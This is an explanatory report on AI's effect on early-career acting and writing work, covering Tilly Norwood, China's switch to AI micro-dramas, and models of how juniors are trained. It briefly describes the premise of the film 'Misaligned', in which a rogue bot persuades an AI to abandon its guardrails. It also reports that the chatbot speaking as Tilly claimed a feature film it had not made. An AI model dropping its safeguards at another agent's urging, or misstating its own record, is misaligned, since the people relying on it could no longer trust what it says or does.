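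Van der Velden also argues that Tilly creates jobs. In CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, published in July 2026, she said her team had grown sixfold since she turned to AI and that her hires included actors. IBC, a broadcasting trade outlet, reports that the team has more than 30 people and that the company runs entry-level placements. If both figures describe the same staff, the team started with about five people.

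The growth may well be real, but it only weakly supports the claim. Particle6 also makes factual television, and by November 2025 it had three AI-driven commissions from Hearst Networks. One was *Streets of the Past*, a series of ten short programmes for the History Channel in the Netherlands, in which a human historian appears in reconstructed scenes from Dutch history. Tilly's fame may have brought in business, but at least some of the new staff presumably owe their jobs to work in which she does not appear. The 25 jobs at this one company also don't show how many actors elsewhere would lose parts if other producers copied the idea.

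Particle6 announced Tilly's first feature, *Misaligned*, on 6 July 2026 (Stein, 2026, *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut 'Misaligned'*). It is a comedy-drama about an AI character with no body or childhood, whom a rogue bot persuades to abandon her guardrails. Directors, writers and editors are to work alongside AI specialists. Van der Velden said the company's earlier work had shown that AI could support this kind of film "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement, and time".

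KYMA's *AI-generated actress on film debut and Hollywood backlash* (2026) reported on 30 September that the chatbot that speaks as Tilly claimed in an interview to have "already made" its feature debut. Two weeks earlier, the official Tilly Norwood website had listed the film, *Misaligned*, as "in development", along with a short film, *Architectrix*. There was no sign of a release by early December 2026. The only finished work on the site was a music video and a film titled *Audition Tape*.

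Tilly has therefore shown that a synthetic character can become famous. Whether one can hold an audience's attention for 90 minutes is still unknown.

### What studios have announced and what they have finished

The major studios' most formal statement on synthetic performers is in the 2026 actors' agreement. They accepted "a principle strongly favoring human performances" and said they did not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value". The studios would not have needed this exception if they had no interest in synthetic performers, though they may only have wanted to keep their options open.

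In finished productions, studios have used generative AI mostly for places and effects. Netflix used it to show a building collapsing in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* (2025). Ted Sarandos, the company's co-chief executive, said the shot took a tenth of the time conventional effects would have needed, and that the show could not otherwise have afforded it. Amazon's *House of David* (2025) used AI-generated images in a sequence about Goliath's origins. In guidance published in August 2025, Netflix told production companies not to use generative AI to replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

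Some announced projects have delivered less than promised. Lionsgate said in September 2024 that Runway would train a model on its film and television library, and a Lionsgate executive predicted savings of millions of dollars. TheWrap reported a year later that the project had run into trouble, partly because even a large studio's library was too small to train a good model. Runway now sells many other companies' models alongside its own, so studios no longer need such a deal to experiment.

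Using AI for visual effects can still take work from newcomers. A producer who generates a battle or a stadium scene doesn't need to hire extras for it, even if the aim was to save money on the location. A count of synthetic performers would not include these lost jobs.

### What viewers say and what they choose

When SAG-AFTRA condemned Tilly Norwood, it said that audiences were not interested in watching computer-generated content without a human experience behind it. Surveys do show unease about AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or piece of text. However, 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell. The question did not mention actors, and people who want to know whether AI made something may still be willing to watch it.

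Experiments that change only the label come closer to measuring the dislike itself. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues showed people only AI-generated paintings, randomly labeling each one as made by a human or by AI. People rated the paintings higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth when they thought a human had made them. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), Zhang and Gosline tested advertising and campaign text. People rated a text higher when they learned that a human expert had written it, but learning that AI was involved did not lower their ratings.

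People's ratings of AI-written stories may not predict what they will give up to read them. In a study reported in 2025, the economist Martin Abel and a colleague at Bowdoin College had ChatGPT write a short story and gave the first part to more than 650 Americans. They told half the participants that AI had written it and the other half that a human had. Those told it was by AI rated the story more predictable and less authentic, but they gave up as much of their pay and time to read the ending as the other group did. Afterwards, nearly 40% of all participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI.

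This is the best reason to doubt that stated dislike predicts viewing. People answering a survey think about AI in general, while someone choosing what to watch is thinking about a particular story and may already want to know how it ends. Viewers may also not know that a performer is synthetic, or not care if the part is small. Still, reading a few more pages is a much smaller commitment than buying a cinema ticket, and none of these experiments tested acting.

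Many people online attacked Coca-Cola's AI-made Christmas advert of 2024, but the research firm System1 tested it on ordinary viewers and gave it 5.9 stars, the highest possible score. The advert was a remake of a much-loved one from 1995, so viewers may have been responding to the familiar lorries and music.

Music has better data on what people actually choose, and the results are less encouraging for AI. In a 2025 Ipsos survey for the streaming service Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries, including the United States and Britain, could not reliably tell AI-generated songs from human ones. Late that year, fully AI-generated tracks made up about a third of the songs added to Deezer each day but only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged most of that listening fraudulent. These figures suggest that being indistinguishable from human work is not enough to win an audience, though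 they don't prove that listeners were avoiding AI, because new songs by unknown humans also get few plays.

The evidence for film and television does not include a synthetic-led production on an ordinary American or British service whose viewing figures can be compared with those of a similar human-led one. Chinese micro-dramas have gone much further in showing synthetic performers to paying audiences.

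### Whether the lowest roles are the most exposed

Among screen roles, crowds are the most exposed to replacement by synthetic performers, followed by one-line parts. A minor character needs few shots, so artists spend less time on it and the software has fewer chances to render it inconsistently. Viewers who would object to a synthetic lead may not notice a synthetic juror. Producers also have little to gain from discovering a day player's talent.

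Losing crowd work would probably harm newcomers' access to the union more than the discovery of talent. Directors learn little about an extra's acting ability from a task like walking past a shop window. But background work is a way to join SAG-AFTRA, and if productions generate their crowds with AI, more people will have to join through a speaking part, which is harder to get.

One-line parts matter more for discovery, because they often give a casting director the first chance to see how someone performs on a professional set. They are also the parts where a synthetic performer and an actor are closest in cost. If an artist needs four hours per shot, using a synthetic performer for a three-shot part such as a barista saves a few hundred dollars, which is hardly worth a dispute with the union. At one hour per shot, the same part would cost about $590, little more than a third of the cost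 of an actor, and productions with dozens of small parts would have good reason to try it.

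## What AI micro-dramas did to acting work in China

China has come closer than any other country to a full-scale trial of synthetic performers. Almost none of its new micro-dramas were AI-generated in early 2025, but more than 95% were a year later. Live-action micro-dramas had just given many untrained people their first screen jobs, so China is the best place to see what happens to newcomers when producers of cheap drama no longer need a cast.

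### The live-action boom

Hengdian, a town of just over 200,000 people in Zhejiang province, has some of China's largest film sets, including a replica of the Forbidden City. *从“横店”到“竖店”* (2026), an article on 中工网 from the Workers' Daily group, reports that 4,016 micro-drama crews started shooting there in 2025, 237% more than in 2024, alongside 505 crews making traditional long series. The title is a local joke because the "heng" in Hengdian means horizontal, while "shu" means vertical, like a phone screen.

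A micro-drama crew has 60 to 90 people and usually shoots for five to ten days, according to a Peking University study of jobs in the industry, *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (张, 蒋 et al., 2026). Stars mattered less than in traditional television, and about half of the actors had no formal training. Some had been IT workers, fitness coaches or wedding hosts. Hengdian's actors' guild graded performers and set standard pay for each grade, from extras up to featured actors. This system was much like the American performer's ladder, except that new shoots began every day. Bi Zhiqiang, an actor who moved to Hengdian in 2021, described "a nonstop stream of roles" in CNN's *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene* (2026).

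The study estimates that micro-dramas directly employed 690,000 people in 2025, including 207,000 extras and 32,000 main actors. They worked an estimated 36.85 million days in total, an average of about 53 days each, so many must have worked only now and then. Actors and crew told CNN that 18- to 20-hour days were standard, and some extras earned as little as 10 yuan ($1.50) an hour.

### The switch in spring 2026

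In February 2026 ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, released the video model Seedance 2.0. In early March, news spread that Hongguo, Douyin's free micro-drama app, had suspended live-action projects in batches and stopped guaranteeing producers a minimum payment. A Douyin vice-president replied that the company was adjusting the guarantees and would keep investing in live action, according to *AI“入侵”短剧，横店准备好了吗？* (2026), an investigation by the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊).

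The guarantees had been worth about 200,000 to 350,000 yuan per title. Shangguan Yunhao, a Hengdian producer, had helped make a 60-episode costume drama in five days for about 200,000 yuan, so a guarantee could cover the whole cost before anyone watched. The platform was in effect paying to try out unknown actors. After the Spring Festival in mid-February, the new projects Shangguan expected did not arrive, and he now runs a dumpling restaurant. *从横店狂飙到好莱坞，短剧产业正在换一种活法* (旭日东升6831, 2026), an article on the business site Huxiu, tells his story.

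In the earlier café example, a synthetic barista saved little because the crew was already there to film the lead. Companies making AI micro-dramas could do without the crew as well as the actors. Zhang Zhen, chief director of a Zhejiang company, said a polished 90-minute AI drama took three to five days to make instead of at least three months, and cost 70–80% less.

### Pay by rank

By July 2026, leading actors' pay had fallen by more than 50% and mid-tier actors' pay by more than 80% on average, while the lowest-ranked extras earned less than 100 yuan a day. *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) cites these figures from the state broadcaster CCTV.

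In this table, the 2023 day rates come from Xinmin Weekly's interviews on several sets and the 2025 rates from the Peking University study. The last column applies CCTV's percentages to the 2025 rates, treating second leads as mid-tier.

| Rank | November 2023 (yuan a day) | 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | 1,000–2,000 | 20,000–30,000 (top leads) | Under 10,000–15,000 |
| Second leads | 500–1,500 | 1,500–2,500 | Under 300–500 |
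| Extras | Not given | 80–150 | Under 100 |

On these figures, a top lead could lose half their pay and still earn several times what leads made in 2023, while a second lead would earn less than before the boom.

The figure for extras is weak evidence of AI's effect, because some already earned only 80 yuan a day in 2025. Extras may have lost more from having fewer days of work. Li Jiao'e, an extra who arrived in Hengdian in late 2024, saw her fee rise from 135 to 300 yuan and worked on about four dramas a month in 2025. In March 2026 she had no work until the end of the month.

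CCTV's percentages could also refer to total earnings rather than day rates. A 24-year-old actor who uses the stage name Junlin told CNN that she worked seven days in June, down from about 25 a month in the spring. The drop in workdays alone would cut her earnings by 72%, and a 29% cut in her day rate would bring the total loss to 80%.

Mid-tier actors probably lost the most because AI replaced mid-budget productions first. 新民周刊 describes one company that planned to make about five live-action titles a month at 1 million to 1.5 million yuan each, cast only top actors and use the profits to support its AI projects. That would keep established leads in work but remove the parts that extras and beginners might move up to.

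### Where the actors went

Xu Peng made nearly ten micro-dramas between July 2025 and the Spring Festival. A company he had worked with told him it had two more planned and hoped he would return. By March it had laid off staff and cut more than half of its live-action projects, and it was making several of the scripts with AI instead. Xu went home to Pingdu, in Shandong province, and went back to selling vegetables, as he had between jobs in 2025. He told 新民周刊 that he had turned down a few live-action offers because budgets and schedules were even tighter than before.

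Others perform for tourists. Luo Xinyuan, 21, has played the martial arts heroine Huang Rong at Hengdian's theme park since May. She works nearly 13 hours a day in peak season but told Chen that she feels more secure than when she always worried about her next job. Yin Jiaxuan, 25, worked in theme parks before he started working in micro-dramas in 2024, and now does both.

Liu Yuzhan became a delivery driver after several months without work, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), a repost of an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report. Oksana, a 26-year-old actress, said many of her peers had moved into livestreaming.

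These accounts show that some companies used AI to produce dramas from scripts they had planned to shoot with actors. Reporters looked for people who had lost work, so it's unclear from the accounts how common such losses were.

### What the 95% figure measures

China's online video association counted about 128,000 new micro-dramas in the first quarter of 2026, about 122,000 of them made with AI. The AI share was close to zero a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI is rewriting China’s filmmaking rulebook, but the script isn’t finished* (2026).

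A large number of new AI titles can produce such a share even if producers keep filming actors as much as before. According to government figures, there were about 1,600 new AI titles a day in the first half of 2026, or about 290,000 in six months. Total output in 2025 was more than 3,000 titles a month, according to the Peking University study. If live action had continued at that rate, its 18,000 titles over the same six months would still have been less than 6% of new releases.

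The association's count implies that about 6,000 titles were made without AI in the first quarter, or 2,000 a month. That suggests a fall of about a third from the university's figure, but the two may not measure the same thing. *短剧内容消费偏好全景观察* (2026), from the entertainment data firm Endata (艺恩), gives just over 3,500 new titles for the first half of 2025, or fewer than 600 a month.

Many of the AI titles did not compete with actors for work, because they are animated comics. One of the year's biggest hits, a series with more than 6 billion views, was an AI comic. Dramas with human-looking characters grew as a share of AI titles during the half-year and exceeded 70% in June, according to 中国证券报 (2026), the China Securities Journal. The 95% figure is for January to March, when comics made up a larger share.

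AI's share of the money is much smaller than its share of titles. The data firm DataEye expects AI dramas and comics to earn 40 billion yuan in China in 2026. DataEye研究院's earlier *2025年微短剧行业数据报告* forecast 121 billion yuan for the whole micro-drama market, which would make AI's share about a third. Outside China, TikTok paid out more than $15 million for micro-dramas in April 2026, with a little over $2 million, or roughly 13%, going to AI titles. But the AI payments had more than quadrupled in a month, so their share may have risen since.

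Viewers watch AI dramas. Douyin gained 221,900 AI titles in the first half of 2026, and they drew 515.7 billion views. Only 2,886 of them, or 1.3%, reached 50 million views, but those must account for at least 38% of the total. Oksana, who lost work to AI, said she was "obsessed" with the AI dramas and fell asleep listening to them. Without comparable figures for live action, the share of the audience that AI has taken is unknown.

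### AI, falling investment and overproduction

The number of crews at Hengdian is a better guide to acting work than the number of titles. The 2024 and late-2025 figures are calculated from the other published figures.

| Period | Micro-drama crews | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 1,190 | 99 |
| January–September 2025 | Just over 2,700 | 300 |
| October–December 2025 | About 1,300 | 440 |
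| January–May 2026 | 1,499 | 300 |

The Huxiu article reports that the 2026 figure was at least 50% lower than a year earlier. That can't be right for the full five months, because Hengdian would have had to host about 3,000 crews in January to May 2025, more than it hosted in the first nine months of that year. A 50% fall from the peak is more plausible. If crews kept arriving at the late-2025 rate until the Spring Festival, an average of about 240 a month arrived afterwards, 45% below that rate.

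Even 240 a month is more than twice the 2024 average, and Hengdian hosted more crews in the first five months of 2026 than in all of 2024. Many of the lost jobs had therefore existed for only about a year. The decline probably continued after May. Xinmin Weekly's reporter, 王, returned in the summer and saw what seemed to be fewer crews than three years earlier. No later count seems to be public, and there is none for Zhengzhou or Xi'an, which each started 400 to 600 micro-dramas a month during the boom.

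Some decline was likely even without AI. Companies made as many dramas as they could, hoping one would become a hit. Most viewers now watched for free, so producers relied heavily on platforms for money. Pan Wei, who founded a Shanghai production company, said AI was not the only cause of the decline, because no industry can grow forever. Yin also blamed falling investment in film and television and changes in platform policy (Jiang, 2026, *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*).

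AI is the most convincing explanation for the timing and speed of the fall, while the earlier boom explains why there was so much work to lose. If overproduction had been the main cause, platforms should have taken fewer dramas of every kind, but they released far more. Companies also switched scripts from live action to AI within weeks of a better video model appearing. The change in platform policy is harder to separate from AI, because a platform with a cheap alternative has less reason to guarantee payments for live action.

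### Small teams and retrained crews

AI has also let some newcomers make dramas they could not have afforded to film. Three people born after 2000 made *The Inverse Zone*, a mystery about monsters. By August 2026 it had three episodes, each with more than a million likes on Douyin. A typical episode cost 4,000 to 5,000 yuan ($593–741), according to *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026). The team wrote the script themselves and spent nearly two months preparing the series. They were new to drama but had made comedy videos for years, and one of them, Hu Hai, had studied directing.

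Reports about tiny AI drama teams often leave out some of the people who did the work. Early in 2026, reports spread that three people had made an 80-episode AI series about the ancient general Huo Qubing for 3,000 yuan and drawn 500 million views. 新民周刊 found that the series was actually two clips, about four and six minutes long. The three core members had a team of nearly 20 behind them and chose 95 final images from 1,700. The figure of 500 million views was a media error.

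Some companies do hire beginners, but as animators. At one in Hangzhou, more than half of the hundred or so animators had entered the field in the previous six months, according to 新民晚报 (2026), a Shanghai evening newspaper. These newcomers could help with simple scenes after about a week of training, whereas beginners once needed six months to a year to learn to do basic animation alone.

Experienced crew have found work too. Qidian Interactive, an AI studio in Wuxi, employs former lighting artists, animators and cinematographers, who use their expertise to write instructions for its software. Ma Shuan, for example, had worked in film for nearly two decades, including on *The Wandering Earth*. But one executive said in Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) that the goal was for every employee to be able to make a drama alone. The studio may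 therefore need fewer people per drama as its software improves.

AI production may provide as much work in total as live action did. A live-action crew puts in 300 to 900 person-days per title during filming, while an AI team of three or four working for a month puts in about 65 to 90. At those rates, roughly three to 14 AI titles take as much work as one live-action title, and in early 2026 companies released about 20 AI titles for each live-action one. However, most AI titles probably take far less work than this estimate assumes, and actors rarely get any of that work.

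### What the regulator has done

In November 2026 China's broadcasting regulator repeated its support for live-action micro-dramas. It told platforms to have people review every title in full before release and promised to act against AI plagiarism and the unauthorised use of faces and voices. In Jiang's account of the announcement, the support for live action comes with no quota or budget.

The review rule may not slow AI production much. Watching 1,600 hour-long titles would take 200 people one eight-hour day, which a large platform can afford. Checks were already strict, yet the total number of AI releases rose. Qin Zijian, who works at a production company, said nearly 70% of its AI dramas failed review in March and April. Some were too violent, and in others a character's face turned into a real star's partway through.

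Other parts of government are encouraging AI production. In May, Shanghai announced help with technology, computing power, training and overseas sales, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to support quality development of AI-powered micro dramas* (2026).

Platforms can change demand for actors more quickly. Wang Jingyi, a producer whose company once started more than ten live-action dramas in a month, had none in May 2026. Her prospects improved in June, when Hongguo launched a plan to support a thousand titles.

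### What carries over to Hollywood

Any similar switch should be slower in Hollywood than in Hengdian. A Chinese producer could move a script from actors to AI without negotiating with a union, whereas American producers bound by a union contract have to give notice and bargain before they use a synthetic performer. Micro-drama viewers also seem to tolerate many flaws. Li Xiaolong, an acting student in Shanghai, said in China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) that they may focus mainly on the plot. Wang, who checked two AI dramas for her company, found characters who suddenly jumped from one place to another. Such flaws would be harder to ignore in an hour-long drama or on a cinema screen.

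But longer AI productions are coming. In October 2026 the Global Times, the state-run newspaper that published Jiang's article, reported that the first fully AI-generated feature with a Chinese cinema permit was about to open. The film's ticket sales and a 2026 count of crews making long series at Hengdian would both be useful evidence. If the count stayed near 505 while micro-drama crews disappeared, AI's effect would seem confined to the cheapest work.

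Cheap productions with little-known casts are the most vulnerable in America too. In China, synthetic performers have already moved from micro-dramas into advertising. Beginners can get their first jobs in these kinds of work, so they could lose opportunities even if the big studios kept their promise to favour human performers.

This may already be happening in Los Angeles. Fancy, a micro-drama producer whose account the Huxiu article repeats, said that 30 or 40 crews a month were shooting there in 2024 and 2025, but only eight in a good month in 2026. Fancy estimated that a live-action title cost at least $200,000, while an AI one cost 30,000 to 50,000 yuan (about $4,400–7,400). Fancy moved some directors and the AI work to China. This is one producer's estimate, and cheap production has not guaranteed a profit, because some platforms now pay only 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for a finished AI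 title.

Live-action micro-dramas can still succeed in America. *Screen Time*, a 57-episode series made under union terms with money from TikTok, has more than 150 million views. Its producer, Issa Rae, was already an established television star.

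## Writers' entry jobs and the training that comes with them

Junior writing jobs teach newcomers more than background acting does. A writers' assistant is hired to take notes, and so spends months listening to professionals plan a season of television. If software takes the notes instead, assistants may lose the chance to listen.

### What the junior jobs involve

| Job | Main tasks | What AI models do well | What is harder to hand over |
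|---|---|---|---|
| Script reader | Summarise scripts, grade them, recommend or reject them | Summaries, character lists, comparing drafts | Deciding whether an odd script works |
| Agency trainee | Post, phones, diaries, tracking submissions, reading | Scheduling, routine messages, record-keeping | Knowing who would like a new writer, and persuading them |
| Writers' assistant | Record the room's discussion, sort ideas by episode, do research | Transcribing, sorting, first-pass research | Telling a passing joke from a decision |
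| Script coordinator | Proofread, format, track revisions, check continuity, send out drafts | Most of the checking and formatting | Taking responsibility when the wrong pages reach the set |
| Staff writer | Pitch ideas, work out stories, write and revise scenes | Offering alternatives, rough drafts from an outline | Ideas that suit this show and this showrunner |

The third column reflects what late-2026 models can generally do with long documents and recordings, but the models may do worse on a particular show. Script coordinators and writers' assistants have the most exposed tasks, because a colleague can quickly check whether a transcript or a page number is right. A reader's verdict is harder to check, because a studio that rejects a script rarely finds out whether it would have made a good film.

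Talent agencies are an obvious place to automate assistants' work, and The Ankler has written about an AI assistant for them called Ari Kang. But trainees do routine tasks partly to get near the people who make decisions. An agent who uses software to manage their diary frees some of a trainee's time, and can either give the trainee more interesting work or stop hiring trainees.

Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that how automation affects workers depends on which of their tasks it removes. If it removes the easy tasks, the rest of the job demands more skill, so pay may rise while fewer people qualify. An assistant who no longer types notes might spend the day on research and pitching, which is close to a staff writer's job. Removing the difficult tasks has the opposite effect. A staff writer who only corrected generated scenes might need less skill than one who invented them,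 and would get less practice at inventing.

### Scripts that nobody would have read

Agencies and studios cannot pay people to read everything writers send them. Software could read the rest, which might help unknown writers while removing reading jobs. It could also reject good scripts because they differ from earlier successes.

Both could happen at once. Suppose a company receives 5,000 scripts a year and 50 are excellent, half of them conventional and half unusual. Its readers have time for 1,000 scripts, picked at random, and they recognise 60% of the excellent ones they read. On average, they find three excellent conventional scripts and three excellent unusual ones.

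Now suppose software reads all 5,000 first. It passes on 70% of the excellent conventional scripts, 10% of the excellent unusual ones and 10% of everything else. The readers then have 515 scripts to read. All these figures are invented, but they show what a company would need to measure:

| Method | Conventional finds | Unusual finds | Scripts people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers only | 3 | 3 | 1,000 |
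| Software first | 10.5 | 1.5 | 515 |
| Software first, with readers sampling its rejections | 11 | 3 | 1,000 |

Putting software first doubles the number of excellent scripts found, from six to 12, but halves the number of unusual ones. It also halves the reading work, and companies will be tempted to save the money. In the last row, the company instead keeps all its readers and has them spend the time saved on 485 scripts chosen at random from the software's rejections. That brings the unusual finds back to three and would also show what kind of script the software was missing.

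A writer whose script is rejected by one company can normally try others. If ten companies' readers judge independently and each has a 20% chance of liking an unusual script, the writer has an 89% chance of at least one yes. If all ten companies use the same software and follow its recommendation, the chance could be as low as 20%. Real readers share some tastes and companies can adjust their software, so the difference would be smaller in practice. It would matter most to writers without an agent, who have no one to get their scripts past the first reading.

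A fair test of AI script coverage would use scripts that were neither included nor described in the model's training data, and the judges would not know whether a person or the AI wrote each report. It would also include unusual scripts that later succeeded. The main risk is that AI coverage will reject such scripts, and judging only how well the summaries read would not detect this.

### How routine work pays for training

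When an employer trains people, rivals can hire them afterwards. The studios in Terviö's model face the same problem, and the economist Gary Becker described it for skills useful at more than one firm.

Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, explains how many professions can afford to train people who may later leave. Juniors do useful routine work for modest pay while they learn. A law firm can charge clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts, so it makes money even if the lawyer leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, training no longer brings in income to offset its cost.

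A company pays a script reader to evaluate each script. After two hundred scripts, the reader has also learned why second acts fail, and perhaps how to discuss the problem with a writer. The company never planned to provide this training, so its loss may go unnoticed when the company cuts the job.

In TheWrap, Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, compares this with Unilever's practice in India of sending new recruits to sell soap in rural communities so that its future managers know how customers buy its products. He fears that people who skip such work will lack knowledge they need for bigger decisions later.

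Skills can also fade in people who already have them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites research on doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the rate at which they found one type of growth when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This suggests that experienced script readers could lose some of their skill if they start relying on AI summaries. It is less direct evidence about beginners, who don't yet have the skill to lose. They might learn faster if they wrote their own verdict before looking at the software's.

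### A condition for training to survive

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo model a junior who has no money to pay for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later. The junior works in exchange for training, and the senior teaches gradually so that the junior stays. AI does the simplest work, so a junior has to know more before being useful, but it can also make a fully trained person more productive.

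Garicano and Rayo divide the output of a fully trained person by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above about 2.72 (the mathematical constant *e*), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

A simplified version, which ignores wages and the cost of teaching, shows where *e* comes from:

1. A fully trained writer produces work worth *Y* a year. The junior works for nothing for *T* years, then leaves and earns *Y* a year. Both people discount the future at a yearly rate *r*.
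2. The junior can leave early and earn only what they can already produce. To keep them, the senior must hold back enough knowledge that waiting for *Y* is always at least as attractive. With *t* years left, the junior's output can therefore be at most Y × e^(−rt).
3. The senior teaches as fast as this limit allows. The junior's output starts at Y × e^(−rT) and grows at rate *r*, which exactly offsets the discounting, so every year of training is worth the same to the senior. The total is T × Y × e^(−rT).
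4. That total is largest when T = 1/r. The junior's output then starts at Y/e, or about 37% of a trained writer's.

If AI can do only work worth less than Y/e, the senior can keep this plan. If AI can do more than that, the junior has to start closer to the finish, so there is less left to teach and less time in which to profit from it. At a discount rate of 20% a year, the results are:

| Trained writer's output ÷ barely useful novice's | Length of training | Senior's gain, compared with the maximum for the same *Y* |
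|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 5 years | 100% |
| 2 | 3.5 years | 94% |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 73% |
| 1.1 | 6 months | 24% |

The gain falls slowly at first and then quickly, so a profession could keep training people through several rounds of better software and then stop soon after the next. Training can still continue at a ratio below *e*, though. If AI also doubled *Y*, the senior's gain at a ratio of 1.5 would be almost one and a half times what it was before AI. Rayo calls this "a race between the two" effects in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

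Screenwriting may have a high ratio because a few successful shows and films earn most of the money, so a writer who can create one is worth far more than one who can only write something better than a generated draft. The bigger difficulty in applying the model is that it assumes the senior both teaches the junior and keeps the profit from the junior's work for years. In television, the showrunner teaches junior writers and the studio pays them, often for only a few months. The studio could therefore cut a job that was worth keeping for the industry as a whole.

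Training can also get worse without anyone losing a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes a model in which each expert needs several novices, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert they work for. When machines take over some tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, so the rest work for weaker experts. Output rises at once because the machines are better at those tasks and more experts can find staff, but the next generation is less skilled because more of them learned from weaker experts.

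In Ide's model, growth continues only if each expert still needs more than one novice after automation. Otherwise the best experts cannot pass on their skill to more people than they replace. In Ide's numerical example, automation cuts that number from 1.7 to 1.2. By the paper's formulas, output immediately rises by 68%, but growth per generation falls from 30% to about 10%, so by the third generation output is slightly lower than it would have been without automation.

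If AI let the best experts run more projects at once, they might take on more novices, and the result could reverse. For example, a good showrunner with two shows could train two assistants. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI is more consistent with a loss of junior work than with such an expansion, but that evidence doesn't cover where the juniors work next. For writers, the equivalent question is whether someone who would once have assisted the showrunner of a well-run drama now learns on a worse show, or alone at home.

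### Junior hiring in other occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing junior jobs comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how far AI can do the tasks involved. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three-fifths grew by about 10%. The exposed group is therefore 19% smaller than if it had grown at the same rate as the other group, compared with 15% smaller in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

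Young people's employment fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do entire tasks. Young people's employment did not fall in the same way in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they report several reasons for doubt:

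- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. Controlling for this halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 percentage points to nine. AI may be replacing what people learn at university, or graduates may have had separate problems since the pandemic.
- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Since mid-2020 they have fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed, and about 13 of those points only undid the pandemic gain.
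- **Other data.** Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll sample but only two in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

Higher interest rates are a less convincing explanation, because controlling for them barely changes the result. Researchers still disagree about whether remote work explains it. Some found that it explained much of the pattern in data from online profiles, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the payroll records.

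Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compare firms instead of occupations. They used LinkedIn profiles and job adverts from more than 280,000 American firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 had by March 2025. Before 2023, junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms. It then fell by about 9% at adopters, relative to the others, within six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in its trend.

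The decline again came mainly from slower hiring. But it began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is very early for software to have replaced so much work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. If those firms were too optimistic about the software, junior jobs could come back. The method also misses firms whose staff use AI but which never posted such an advert.

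These results seem to conflict with several experiments, listed in Garicano's *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), in which AI helps beginners most. Among 4,867 software developers at three companies, those given an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained more. However, an employer whose juniors each do more may need fewer of them. Garicano also distinguishes AI that a novice consults, which a script reader could work with, from AI that does the work by itself, which could replace the reader.

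Evidence from other countries is mixed. According to ProMarket, Swedish employers whose work is highly exposed to AI have cut hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds, and changes in departures were only about a quarter as large as the changes in hiring. Swedish rules generally protect longer-serving staff from dismissal, which makes it easier to stop hiring than to lay people off. Ide cites a Danish study that found widespread chatbot use but little measurable effect on earnings.

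### Why television writing may differ

Most of these studies follow people with continuing jobs. The main ADP sample includes only full-time employees, and neither American study isolates writers' rooms. An effect of 9% or 19% would also be hard to detect in Hollywood, where lower-level television writing jobs fell by 46% in one season as production shrank.

A writers' room closes at the end of the season, and staff are hired again for the next one. A showrunner can therefore drop the assistant's job without dismissing anyone, and the change could spread through the industry in a year or two. An office that stops hiring juniors, by contrast, still has those it hired the year before, who may be promoted. Experienced writers also have to be rehired, so they are less protected than senior staff elsewhere.

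In Garicano and Rayo's model, a junior pays for training by working for less, but union minimum pay rules this out. The WGA's staffing minimums protect some writing jobs whether or not software could do the work. Writers' assistants do not count toward these minimums, so the jobs below staff writer could disappear while every show still met its minimum.

Showrunners may also want to keep an assistant because they trust that person in the room or can promote them to writer next season. Assistants cost little compared with the rest of a production, so replacing one with software saves little, although the savings may matter more to a studio making dozens of shows.

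### Robichaux, Mann and Elsakr

TheWrap's 2025 article set out the main disagreement about these jobs. Van Robichaux, who got his agent through an assistant's recommendation, argued that every major Hollywood producer started in the kind of low-level job that is now going away. Scott Mann of Flawless AI replied that AI would let beginners make films from the start. Hannah Elsakr, a vice-president at Adobe, expected newcomers to skip the routine work and begin at a higher level. She said more demanding work might help companies spot the "real gems" earlier and promote them faster.

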